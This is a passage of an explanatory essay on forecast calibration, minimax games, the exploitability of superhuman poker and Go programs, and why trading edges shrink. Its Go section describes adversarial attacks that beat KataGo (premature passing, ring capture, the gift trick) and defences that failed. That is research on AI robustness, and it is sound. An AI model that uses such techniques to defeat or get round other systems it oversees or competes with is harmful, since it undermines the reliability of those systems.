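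The Brier score, which is the average squared error, is 0 for the first forecaster and 0.25 for the second. It is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part. The calibration part measures how far each forecast is from the frequency of rain on the days when the forecaster used it, and is zero for both forecasters. The refinement part measures how mixed those days were between wet and dry. The second forecaster gives wet and dry days the same forecast, so the whole 0.25 comes from poor refinement.

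Calibration is also easy to add afterwards. If it has rained on 40% of the days when a forecaster said 70%, anyone can replace the next 70% with 40%. Foster and Hart proved that making this correction every day removes the calibration part of the score in the long run, even if an opponent controls the weather. Relabelling forecasts can't fix poor refinement, because that requires knowing which days are more likely to have rain.

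A stricter test is unlikely to help, because of a result by Alvaro Sandroni that Foster and Vohra (2011) describe in *Calibration*, a survey of the field. The result applies to any test that gives its verdict after a finite number of days and that someone who knew the true probabilities would almost certainly pass. A forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the weather can pass it just as reliably by randomising their forecasts.

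Calibrated forecasts are still useful to someone who has to act on them. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) considers forecasts that, for each possible action, are right on average across the occasions that call for it. For a person who knows nothing more about the forecasts, no other strategy has a better worst case than treating them as true.

### The value of a game

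The forecaster's success and limits both follow from a theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928 about two-player zero-sum games, in which one side gains whatever the other loses. A mixed strategy is a plan to choose among moves at random with set probabilities.

Hart states the minimax theorem in a way that shows why it is surprising. Suppose that a player who knew the opponent's mixed strategy could always find a reply that averages at least v. Then the player has a single mixed strategy that averages at least v against every strategy the opponent might use, without knowing which one the opponent has chosen. This kind of inference is not valid in general. For example, every child has a mother, but no woman is the mother of every child. The inference is valid here because each side has finitely many moves and can randomise.

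Hart used the theorem to give a short proof that calibration is possible. A forecaster who knew the opponent's strategy could be calibrated by announcing each day's chance of rain, rounded to a convenient number. By the theorem, some randomised strategy does as well against every opponent. Hart's proof guarantees an average error of at most 10 percentage points after 1,000 days. Lowering that limit to one point takes a million days, or about 2,700 years.

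The value of the game is the largest average result a player can guarantee. The opponent can hold the player to that value, so neither side can expect to do better against a perfect opponent.

A small example shows how this limits intelligence. One guard protects two sites, which hold goods worth 3 and 1. Each night an attacker goes to one site and takes everything if the guard is absent, or nothing otherwise. The attacker may know how often the guard visits each site, but not where the guard is on a given night.

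If the guard covers the richer site with probability p, the average loss is 3(1 − p) from an attack there and p from an attack on the poorer site. Raising p reduces the first loss and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. Setting 3(1 − p) = p gives p = 0.75.

| Nights at the richer site | Average loss if the richer site is attacked | Average loss if the poorer site is attacked | Worst case |
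|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The attacker's matching strategy is to go to the richer site on only a quarter of nights. A guard who stays at the richer site then loses goods worth 1 on three-quarters of nights, and a guard who stays at the poorer site loses goods worth 3 on one-quarter. Either way, the average loss is 0.75 a night, which is the value of the game. Against this attacker, even a brilliant guard does no better than one who tosses a coin. Adding a second guard of any ability cuts the loss to zero, because both sites are then covered.

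Randomising limits the guard's loss only on average, and only while the attacker can't see which site the guard has chosen. If the attacker could see it, a guard following the 75% plan would lose an average of 1.5 a night. Staying at the richer site every night would be better, because the guard would then lose 1.

### What intelligence still buys

A player has to find the best strategy before using it, and in a large game a more capable player may get much closer to the game's value than a less capable one. A guard who splits the nights evenly between two sites can lose twice as much as necessary, and one who always protects the richer site can lose a third more than necessary. With two sites, finding the best strategy takes only a line of algebra, but the number of possible strategies grows quickly in larger games. Foster and Vohra count the fixed plans open to a forecaster who chooses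 each day's forecast based on the weather so far. With 11 possible forecasts and only ten days, their formula gives about 10¹⁰⁶⁵ plans. Hart's proof shows that a good mixture of such plans exists, but does not construct one. Simple methods are known for ordinary calibration, but *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (2024) reports that the general procedure is computationally hard to carry out for some stricter kinds.

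Intelligence can also help when the opponent makes mistakes. A guard following the 75% plan loses 0.75 a night whichever site the attacker chooses, so the loss is the same if the attacker picks by tossing a fair coin. A guard who noticed the coin tossing and stayed at the richer site would lose only 0.5. If the attacker always went for the richer site, a guard who stayed there would lose nothing.

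Exploiting an attacker's mistake is risky. A guard who always stays at the richer site loses 1 a night once the attacker notices and switches to the other. An attacker might even play badly for a while to encourage this. But the guard can benefit from some mistakes without taking this risk. If a third site has goods worth 0.5, the guard can leave it unprotected, because an attacker who goes there gets less than the 0.75 available elsewhere. In games with many moves, opponents have many chances to make such mistakes, so a player can win often without taking the risk of exploiting them.

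The largest gains may come from changing the game, because the value of 0.75 limits only what either side can achieve by playing this one well. The guard could reduce the loss to zero by hiring a colleague, or by moving all the goods to one site and staying there. Splitting the goods equally, with 2 at each site, would raise the best guard's loss to 1 a night. The attacker can change the game too, for instance by bribing someone to reveal where the guard will be.

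### Where real contests differ

Real opponents usually have some interests in common. An attacker who smashes a door worth 5 to steal goods worth 1 leaves the two sides worse off in total, and both might prefer a deal. When a game isn't zero-sum, no single value fixes what each side can expect. Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, studied players who make calibrated forecasts of each other and choose the best reply each time. Their play approaches a correlated equilibrium, a pattern in which nobody gains by departing from their own part, as when drivers obey a traffic light. A game can have many such patterns, and some may be much better for everyone than others. The players' forecasting rules affect which one they reach. Intelligence might therefore help both sides find a better pattern, or help one side steer play towards a pattern it prefers at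 the other's expense.

The theorem also assumes a finite list of moves. Hart gives the example of a game in which two players each name a whole number and the higher number wins. Any strategy, even a random one, nearly always loses to somebody who names large enough numbers, so the game has no value and no safe way to play. An arms race without a natural stopping point is somewhat similar. In other contests the list is finite but nobody knows all of it, and a more inventive opponent is most dangerous there. If the attacker can dig a tunnel that the guard never thought of, the 0.75 that the guard calculated no longer bounds the loss.

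An average can also be the wrong measure. When both sides in the guard game play optimally, the attacker gets nothing on six nights in 16, takes the poorer site's goods on nine, and takes the richer site's goods on one. Over a year these losses average out, but if losing the richer site would ruin the owner, the one-in-16 chance of that each night matters more than the average.

Finally, real players have limited computing power. Computers often produce "random" numbers from a starting number by a fixed rule, so an opponent who works out both can calculate every draw in advance. The randomising player is then as exposed as Moriarty was. Limits on computation can also protect whoever is testing a forecaster. Foster and Vohra's survey describes a test, devised by Lance Fortnow and Vohra, that avoids Sandroni's result in practice. It treats the data as a large number followed by a list of factors,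 and fails any forecaster who does not give a high probability to correct lists when they appear. The test can check a list by multiplying, but an ignorant forecaster could pass only by finding the factors of large numbers, for which no efficient method is publicly known on ordinary computers.

Go is a finite game, so the theorem gives it a value, but it is far too large for anyone to calculate perfect play by checking every possibility. Even superhuman programs rely on approximations, which can leave weaknesses for an opponent to find.

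## What superhuman game programs show

Games are the cleanest test of how much superior ability helps against an opponent, because the rules are fixed and the results are exact. Researchers can also use them to measure a program's average-case strength separately from its worst-case strength. Average-case strength is how well the program does against the opponents it usually meets, and worst-case strength is how well it does against the opponent best suited to beating it. The top poker and Go programs both beat professionals, but their worst-case strength differs greatly.

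### Exploitability

A strategy's exploitability is how far its average result falls short of the value of the game against its most damaging opponent. The guard who split the nights evenly between two sites could lose an average of 1.5 a night in a game whose value was a loss of 0.75, so the plan's exploitability was 0.75.

In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move a third of the time has an exploitability of zero. Suppose a player instead chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. This player does just as well against someone who picks at random, but loses an average of a quarter of a point per round to someone who always picks paper.

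Match results can hide a program's weakness. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compares programs for the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Programs that were closely matched against each other had win rates 28 percentage points apart against an opponent trained specifically to beat them, although this comparison rests on one training run for each.

### Poker

Strong poker programs usually learn by counterfactual regret minimisation. The program plays against a copy of itself and, for each decision, keeps a running total of how much better each alternative would have done. This total is the alternative's regret, and the program chooses moves with higher regret more often.

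If two copies playing rock-paper-scissors both start with rock, paper would have won, so they switch to paper. Scissors would have beaten paper, so regret for scissors builds up until they start playing it too. The copies keep changing their play, but their average over all rounds approaches a third for each move. Likewise, in any two-player zero-sum game, once neither copy could have gained much by sticking to some other strategy throughout, neither copy's average strategy can lose much to any opponent.

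The program Cepheus used a faster version of this method to play heads-up limit Texas hold'em, which has two players and fixed bet sizes. In 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues reported in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that 68.5 days of computing on 200 machines had reduced Cepheus's exploitability to 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. If the big blind, a forced bet that sets the stakes, is $100, a perfect opponent gains less than 10 cents a hand beyond the value of the game.

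Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially solved" because a person could not reliably detect such a small flaw in a lifetime of play. Someone who used the best possible counter-strategy for 12 hours a day over 70 years would play about 61 million hands and still have about a one-in-20 chance of finishing behind.

"Solved" here means that Cepheus's average losses are bounded. It still loses individual hands, and can lose for a whole evening, because a typical swing on one hand is about $500 at these stakes. The bound also depends on the seat, because the dealer has an advantage worth about $9 a hand. As the dealer, Cepheus will win at least $8.77 a hand on average, however intelligent its opponent is.

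No-limit hold'em, in which players choose how much to bet, has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to handle the same way. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes how their program Libratus used an approximation. Libratus first solved a simplified game that treated similar bets and hands as identical. During play, it worked out a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand, under a constraint meant to leave the opponent no better off than against the first strategy, however the opponent played.

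In one small test game, the constrained method lowered exploitability from 41 to 10 thousandths of a big blind, while a shortcut that assumed the opponent would keep to the expected strategy raised it to 397. The shortcut did better than the constrained method in another test game, so it was unreliable but not always bad. Brown and Sandholm could calculate exploitability exactly only in small games like these. For full no-limit poker, they had match results and a theorem that bounds the damage from errors in the program's estimates.

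In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading poker specialists over 20 days. It won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand, or $14.70 if the big blind is $100. The professionals looked for bet sizes that the program handled badly, and each night it calculated better responses to some of the sizes they had used most. It mostly avoided the risk of trying to exploit the professionals' own mistakes.

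Pluribus followed in 2019 and played six-player no-limit hold'em. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* reports that it won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand (standard error 25) over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. When five copies of Pluribus played a single professional, over another 10,000 hands in total, the program won 32 thousandths per hand (standard error 15).

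These results are less certain than those for Libratus, and they come with no guarantee. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can calculate a safe strategy alone, but this does not work with more players. Brown and Sandholm give the example of lemonade sellers on a circular path who each want to be as far from the others as possible. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, meaning that no seller gains by moving, but there are infinitely many such arrangements. If each seller picks a place from a different one, two may end up side by side. Pluribus played a fixed strategy, and its steady results suggest that the professionals found no weakness in 12 days, though a longer match might have gone differently. Brown and Sandholm note that programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 beat top players at first, but that people learned to beat them with more experience.

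### The attack on KataGo

Go is a board game in which players surround territory and capture groups of stones by enclosing them. KataGo, a free Go program that learned by playing against itself, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and a search to look ahead. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. With a few thousand visits, KataGo is much stronger than any human.

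Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat the Go program KataGo. Each attacker played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When looking ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies, but it could not see the network's internal settings. It started by playing at random against early, weak versions of KataGo.

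The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules in use. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against premature passing, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Repeating the training against the repaired program produced a different attack. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo playing with 4,096 visits and without the new rule. Training it took 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

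The attacker beats KataGo but is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs. KataGo beats those amateurs, so a single ranking by skill cannot predict who will win each matchup among the three.

People can copy the method. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anybody. Other people have used ring attacks against several other leading Go programs.

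In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one, as 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. Shin started each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. So the best player in the world needed a two-stone advantage in normal play, while a much weaker player with the right method could win after giving KataGo nine stones. The versions and conditions differed, but hardly by enough to explain that gap.

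But the weakness was hard to find. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals studied with it, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these flaws before. Finding the ring attack took the equivalent of more than 2,200 days of computing on a single graphics processor, as well as a copy of the program to practise against.

### Three defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of KataGo's practice games from positions with a ring attack under way. The original attacker soon stopped working, but after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the updated program at 4,096 visits.

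Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested this defence and two others more thoroughly, and found that new attacks beat all three. One of the two additional defences trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The other replaced the type of neural network, in case the old type was causing the blind spot.

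| Defence | New attack | KataGo-style program's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
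| Nine-round arms race | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different type of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from taking one back. The other successful attacks were mostly new versions of the ring. These versions look much alike to people and are about equally easy for them to defend against. Novices can learn the defence quickly, but KataGo had to learn each version more or less separately.

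Stopping an attack that stayed the same took little computing. In the arms race, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the attacker it had just trained on, and finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. But the final attacker needed only 26% as much computing as the program it was attacking, and the separately trained one needed less than 5%. Continual training against new attacks can therefore, at best, keep the weakness in check.

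### Would more search or training fix it?

One could reply that KataGo was not good enough yet. With unlimited search it would play perfectly, and no attack could work. The practical question is how quickly the weakness shrinks as search increases.

The attacker's win rate against the original KataGo fell slowly as search increased, from 97% at 4,096 visits to 82% at a million and 72% at ten million, though the last two figures come from only 50 games each. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. More search helped the version that had been through the arms race to a greater degree. Raising the visits from 512 to 4,096 cut one attacker's win rate from 81% to 4%, but the last attacker from the arms race still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

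More training also helped but did not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues found that after KataGo had practised on ring positions, the attacker needed more computing for each percentage point of win rate. They thought that with much more practice, finding attacks might take too much computing. Tseng and colleagues likewise think training on a large enough collection of attacks might be a complete defence, but neither team has shown that more training would achieve this. The weakness probably comes from self-play itself, because a program that plays only against itself may rarely see the odd positions an attacker creates. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* describes a related argument by Zhou and Riis that programs trained this way can become champions without becoming true experts.

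Both teams suggested training against a varied population of opponents instead. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of this idea in a fighting game. Population methods made programs harder to exploit, but a newly trained opponent still learned to beat every program more than half the time. People could also beat the programs fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment.

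Other training methods help in some games but not in others. *GARIP* (2026) studies a method that keeps a program from cycling through the same strategies by tying its learning to a running average of its past strategies. The method made programs harder to exploit in games where ordinary self-play cycles this way. In a game where it doesn't, ordinary self-play produced the program that was hardest to exploit, but a freshly trained opponent still won a quarter of its games against that program.

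No published defence appears to have made a top Go program safe against new attacks. In August 2026 the Chinese champion Ke Jie said that people could now beat the strongest programs by "playing dumb", even after giving the programs a nine-stone handicap, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His claim is a player's account rather than a controlled test, but it is consistent with the earlier experiments.

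Cepheus and KataGo therefore differ mainly in whether their losses to the worst possible opponent have a known limit, rather than in skill. The method behind Cepheus reduces that loss, and its makers could calculate how much remained. KataGo is trained to win against itself, which has made it very strong on average but doesn't limit how badly it can lose to an unusual opponent. Nobody can calculate KataGo's exploitability, and each successful attack gives only a lower bound on it.

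### Contests without a fixed list of moves

Neither result carries over directly to computer security or markets. The guarantee for Cepheus covers only the strategies that the rules of hold'em allow. In security, nobody has a complete list of moves, and an attacker may find one that the defender never considered. Defenders can therefore measure their weakness only by attacking their own systems and seeing what works, as researchers do with KataGo.

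Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be harder to achieve in settings more open than Go, since Go has few legal moves and its programs are already far above human level. That is plausible, and it might suggest that weaker attackers will do even better in those settings. But the attackers in Go had an unusual advantage. They could play as many games as they liked against a copy that never changed, and a loss used up only computing time. A burglar or a hacker may get only a few attempts before the defender notices and changes something. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

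Markets also differ in having many participants. Even a trader who calculated an equilibrium exactly would, like the lemonade sellers, get a result that depends on what everyone else has chosen.

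## Why a trading edge shrinks when it is used

Traders who exploit a profitable pattern in a market can unintentionally erase it, even if nobody is trying to defeat them. Suppose share prices tend to fall on Fridays and rise on Mondays. Traders who notice will buy on Friday and sell on Monday. Each purchase raises Friday's price slightly and each sale lowers Monday's, until the difference is too small to be worth trading.

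Yudkowsky (2009) says in *Markets are Anti-Inductive* that the Dow Jones share index once had a weekly pattern, which disappeared after someone noticed and published it. He calls such an environment "anti-inductive" because the usual inference from past to future stops working once enough people make it. If a coin of unknown bias has landed heads nine times in a row, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of another head at ten in eleven. If the coin behaved like a market and everyone else had watched the same nine tosses, the chance would be back to about a half.

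A commenter on Yudkowsky's post, behemoth, objected that beliefs do not change how a coin lands. If people could buy a contract that pays $1 when the coin lands heads, its price would rise to about 91 cents, and the coin would still land heads about 91% of the time. A buyer could predict the coin quite well and still expect no profit. Events can therefore be predictable even when price changes are not. Yudkowsky added a note that the coin was a humorous exaggeration and that "heads" stood for an unusually high return.

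In the same thread, Yudkowsky suggested that once investors relied on mortgage defaults being unrelated, defaults would start to happen together. Another commenter, Vilhelm_S, replied that buying mortgages does not in itself make homeowners default at the same time, and that the investors' models had been wrong from the start. A third pointed out that companies losing money on mortgages also employ people who have mortgages. So trading, like a published forecast, can change the underlying facts, but only if something connects the trades to those facts.

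Traders will also leave a pattern in place if they can't profit from removing it. The prices of two shares in the same company stay nearly identical however many people know that they do, because nobody can make money by driving them apart.

### Why some profit has to remain

If trading removed every profitable pattern, nobody would have a reason to look for one. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz used this puzzle to argue against the strict form of the efficient markets hypothesis, which holds that prices fully reflect all available information.

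Their model has a safe asset and a risky one. Anyone who pays a fixed cost learns part of the risky asset's return in advance, but nobody can foresee the rest. Traders who don't pay see only the price, but they know from experience how prices and returns are related.

When traders pay for news and it is good, they buy, and the price rises. If nothing else moved the price, everyone else could infer the news from the price for free, so the informed traders would stop paying. But once nobody paid, the price would contain no news, and the first trader to pay again would have a large advantage. So as long as information costs something, a market whose prices reveal everything has no stable state.

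Real prices also move for reasons unrelated to news, as when a pension fund sells shares to pay its members. Grossman and Stiglitz represent this noise as random changes in the supply of the risky asset. An uninformed trader who sees a high price can't tell whether the news is good or the supply is small, so the price reveals only part of what the informed traders know. In this "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", as Grossman and Stiglitz call it, informed traders keep enough profit to cover the cost of their information.

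Being informed becomes less of an advantage as more traders pay for information, because uninformed traders can infer more of the news from the price, and each informed trader has fewer uninformed traders to profit from. Traders keep buying information until the gain from it only just covers its cost.

Better analysis earns a return only while other traders lack it. Suppose that uninformed traders lose $500,000 a year to informed ones, who share it equally, and that each informed trader spends $10,000 a year on research. Up to 50 traders will do the research. A trader who could do the same research for $2,000 would make a profit of $8,000 a year. If everyone could do it for $2,000, up to 250 traders would, and the $8,000 profit would disappear. The $500,000 would also shrink, because prices would reflect more of what informed traders know.

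In the model, all traders are alike, so informed traders end up no better off than the rest after paying for their information. Extra noise makes information more valuable at first, but more traders then buy it, until prices reveal exactly as much as before. As the information on sale becomes nearly perfect, the proportion of traders who buy it falls towards zero, because those who have it trade on it so strongly that everyone else can infer it from the price.

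### What happened to published patterns

Academic journals provide a test of these ideas, because they give patterns away on known dates. McLean and Pontiff (2017), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 variables that 80 published studies had linked to later share returns. Examples include a company's size and how its price had recently moved. For most variables, they bought the fifth of shares that should do best and sold short the fifth that should do worst. (To sell short is to borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less.)

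They then compared each strategy's returns in three periods. In the period the original study had analysed, the average strategy earned 0.582% a month. Compared with that period, returns were 26% lower between the end of the study's data and its publication, a gap of 56 months on average, and 58% lower after publication.

The gap before publication helps separate two explanations for lower returns, overfitting and trading by people who learned of the pattern. Overfitting means mistaking luck for a pattern. Researchers who test 1,000 worthless variables at the usual 5% significance level should expect about 50 to look useful. Luck does not carry over to new data, so overfitting lowers returns as soon as the original data end, whether or not anyone has read the study. Most of the people who traded on the pattern learned of it only when the study came out.

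A strategy that earned $100 in the original data would, on average, have earned $74 between the end of that data and publication, and $42 after publication. Overfitting accounts for at most $26 of the $58 fall, and possibly less, because some traders probably saw early drafts and began trading before publication. The remaining $32 is McLean and Pontiff's minimum estimate of the effect of publication.

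Trading became cheaper over the same decades, which could have weakened the patterns even without publication. To check this, McLean and Pontiff compared each strategy with the others in the same month, and publication was still associated with a 53% fall in returns. Other evidence also suggests that trading on the patterns reduced the returns. After publication, the shares involved changed hands more often, and short sellers focused more on those predicted to do badly. Returns were also generally higher for patterns in shares that are risky or expensive to trade, where it is harder to profit from a wrong price. If the original returns had only compensated investors for risk, publication should not have changed them.

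Some of the evidence is ambiguous. Returns fell the most for the strategies that originally had the highest returns. This would happen if traders went after the best opportunities, but also if the highest original returns had owed the most to luck.

Individual patterns vary widely. McLean and Pontiff cite Jegadeesh and Titman, who found that returns to momentum, the tendency of stocks that have recently done well to keep doing well, rose after they published the pattern in 1993. McLean and Pontiff also cite Schwert, who found that funds built on two other famous patterns no longer beat the market.

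Later studies differ on how much of the original evidence was sound. Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020), in *Replicating Anomalies*, re-examined 452 patterns while giving less weight to the smallest companies, and 65% of them failed an ordinary test of statistical significance. Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies across the Globe*, followed 241 patterns in 39 countries and found a reliable fall in returns after publication only in the United States. This second result suggests that publication does not remove a pattern everywhere. It is stronger evidence against the view that the patterns were mostly luck, because luck in American data should not have produced returns abroad. Many of the patterns were probably real, with traders removing them mainly where trading was easiest.

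### Price impact

An edge is the expected profit per unit traded from knowing something that prices do not yet reflect. A trader can lose an edge by publishing it, but even a secret edge shrinks when it is used, because the trader's own orders move the price against the trader, an effect called price impact.

The economist Albert Kyle explained in 1985 why a secretive trader's orders would move prices. In Kyle's model, one trader knows what a share is really worth, and others buy and sell for unrelated reasons. The dealers who set the price see only the total of all orders. They know that heavy buying may come from someone with good news, so they raise the price in proportion to the buying. The amount by which each extra share moves the price is called Kyle's lambda.

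Suppose the informed trader knows that a share is worth $10 more than its current price, and every 1,000 shares bought raise the price by $1. An order for 10,000 shares would raise the price by the full $10 and leave no profit. The most profitable order is for 5,000 shares, which would raise the price by $5, half of the trader's edge, and leave a gain of $5 per share, or $25,000 in all. Lambda, the price increase per share bought, is smaller when other people trade more, because their orders make the informed trader's orders harder to detect.

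Traders split a large order into many small ones and carry them out over minutes or days, but each one still moves the price. *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) explains that this impact soon becomes the main cost of a large order.

Measured impact does not grow in proportion to the size of the order, as it does in Kyle's model. It grows roughly with the square root, so an order four times as large moves the price about twice as far. The usual formula is

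price movement = c × daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily volume),

where daily volatility is the typical size of a day's price change. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, found an average c of 0.842 for shares in Tokyo. For a share that typically moves 2% a day, an order for 1% of the day's volume would move the price by about 0.17%, and an order for 4% would move it by about 0.34%.

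They had records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over nearly eight years, and used them to measure the exponent for all the heavily traded shares. An exact square root has an exponent of 0.5, and their 2,299 measurements averaged 0.489. When they simulated a market with an exponent of exactly 0.5 and measured it in the same way, they also got 0.489, so the small shortfall probably comes from the method. *Anomalous price impact* cites an older estimate of about 0.7 for London. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) found an exponent of 0.50 for Apple shares, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.66.

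Skilful traders don't seem to escape the rule. When Sato and Kanazawa measured the exponent separately for 1,293 active traders, the average was 0.493, and the estimates varied little more than chance would produce. Trading more slowly doesn't seem to help much either. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) calls it deeply counter-intuitive that the impact of an order of a given size does not depend on how quickly the trader carries it out. Skill could still reduce c, which determines how much an order of a given size costs, but Sato and Kanazawa leave open what makes c larger or smaller.

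Researchers disagree about why orders move prices. In Kyle's account, prices move because dealers suspect that an order contains information. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) argues from Tokyo data that the cause is mechanical, partly because the impact of even a single small order follows a square-root law once the market has had time to digest it. If so, an order would move the price against the trader even if the trader hid the reason for it perfectly.

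### How much an edge is worth

A worked example shows how impact limits profit. Suppose that $100 million of a share changes hands each day, and that the average cost of impact per dollar traded is 2% multiplied by the square root of the trader's share of that volume. A trader with an edge e who trades an amount Q makes

profit = Q × (e − 2% × √(Q ÷ $100 million)).

With an edge of 1%, trading $1 million costs 0.2% in price impact and earns $8,000. Trading $5 million costs about 0.45% and earns about $28,000. At $25 million, the impact equals the edge and the profit is zero. Beyond that, the trader loses money despite being right about the share.

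The best amount lies in between. Each extra dollar traded brings in e but also makes the rest of the order more expensive. Including that effect, it costs 3% × √(Q ÷ $100 million). Profit is highest when this cost equals e. For an edge of 1%, the square root is then one-third, so the best order is one-ninth of the daily volume, or about $11 million. At that size, impact uses up two-thirds of the edge.

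| Edge | Best amount to trade | Average cost of impact | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $2.8 million | 0.33% | $4,600 |
| 1% | $11.1 million | 0.67% | $37,000 |
| 2% | $44.4 million | 1.33% | $296,000 |
| 3% | $100 million | 2.00% | $1,000,000 |

Impact therefore caps the profit from any given edge, however much money the trader has. But the cap rises with the cube of the edge. A trader whose edge is twice as large can trade four times as much and earn twice as much per dollar traded, so the maximum profit is eight times as large. A modest advantage in prediction can be worth a lot, provided that other traders don't share it.

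Profit rises with the cube of the edge only if impact grows with exactly the square root of order size. If impact were proportional to order size, as in Kyle's model, profit would rise only with the square of the edge. The confidence interval for Apple shares is consistent with powers from about 2.5 to 4.1.

The larger entries in the table are also the least reliable. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) says the square-root rule holds approximately for orders that are a small enough share of volume and are executed neither very fast nor very slowly. An edge of 2% calls for an order equal to 44% of a day's trading volume, and an edge of 3% calls for all of it, so the profits in those rows are extrapolations. The rule may also overstate the cost of very small orders. *Diffusive in plain sight* (2026) derives an impact that is proportional to the trading rate at low rates and follows the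 square root only at higher ones.

Traders can partly avoid this limit by spreading their money across shares. A trader who divides $11 million equally among ten such shares, with the same 1% edge in each, pays about 0.2% in impact and earns about $88,000, instead of $37,000 from putting it all in one. With enough money to trade the most profitable amount in each share, the trader could earn $370,000. A system that could find small edges in thousands of markets at once would gain a lot this way, but the number of markets and the volume in each are finite.

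### The Medallion fund

The best-known challenge to the idea that edges disappear is the Medallion fund, a computer-driven fund owned by the American firm Renaissance Technologies. Whyte (2020), in *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims*, reports that it returned an average of 66% a year before fees between 1988 and 2018, without a losing year. Finance professor Bradford Cornell called it "the ultimate counterexample" to market efficiency. The returns are more impressive because they are net of trading costs, including the fund's own price impact. LeCompte, in *Proof of Superior Investment Expertise?*, gives the compound return as 63.3% a year.

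The fund has not grown nearly that fast. A $10 billion fund that reinvested all its profits at 63.3% would have more than $1.3 trillion after ten years and about $180 trillion after 20, more than the entire US stock market is worth. From 2010 to 2018 Medallion earned over 29% every year after fees, but its assets stayed at about $10 billion because it paid its profits out. It has been closed to outside money since 1993.

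The fund's payouts suggest that additional money would have earned much less than 29% a year. Few investments offer that return, so the owners had good reason to leave their own money in if it would have earned anything close to that. Closing the fund to outsiders is weaker evidence, since insiders might simply have wanted to keep the returns for themselves. Campbell Harvey, a finance professor at Duke University, told Whyte that funds with a good idea often take on more money, and that their profitability falls as they put the money into the same strategies.

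Medallion's edge on each trade seems to be tiny. Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive, reportedly told a friend that the fund was right on 50.75% of its millions of trades. If every win and loss were the same size, it would gain an average of 1.5% of the amount at risk per trade. Over 100 independent trades, luck would affect the result far more than this edge, but over a million, the expected gain would be 15 times the typical variation due to luck, and a losing year would be almost impossible. Real trades are not fully independent, but the calculation shows how a tiny edge can produce steady profits.

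A small edge can also produce large returns if the fund uses it often enough. Medallion borrows heavily to enlarge its positions and usually holds them briefly. A hypothetical fund that traded five times its capital every day for 260 days and kept 0.05% of each dollar traded would earn 65% a year. Trading thousands of small, short-lived positions also limits price impact, because each order takes up little of the volume in any one market.

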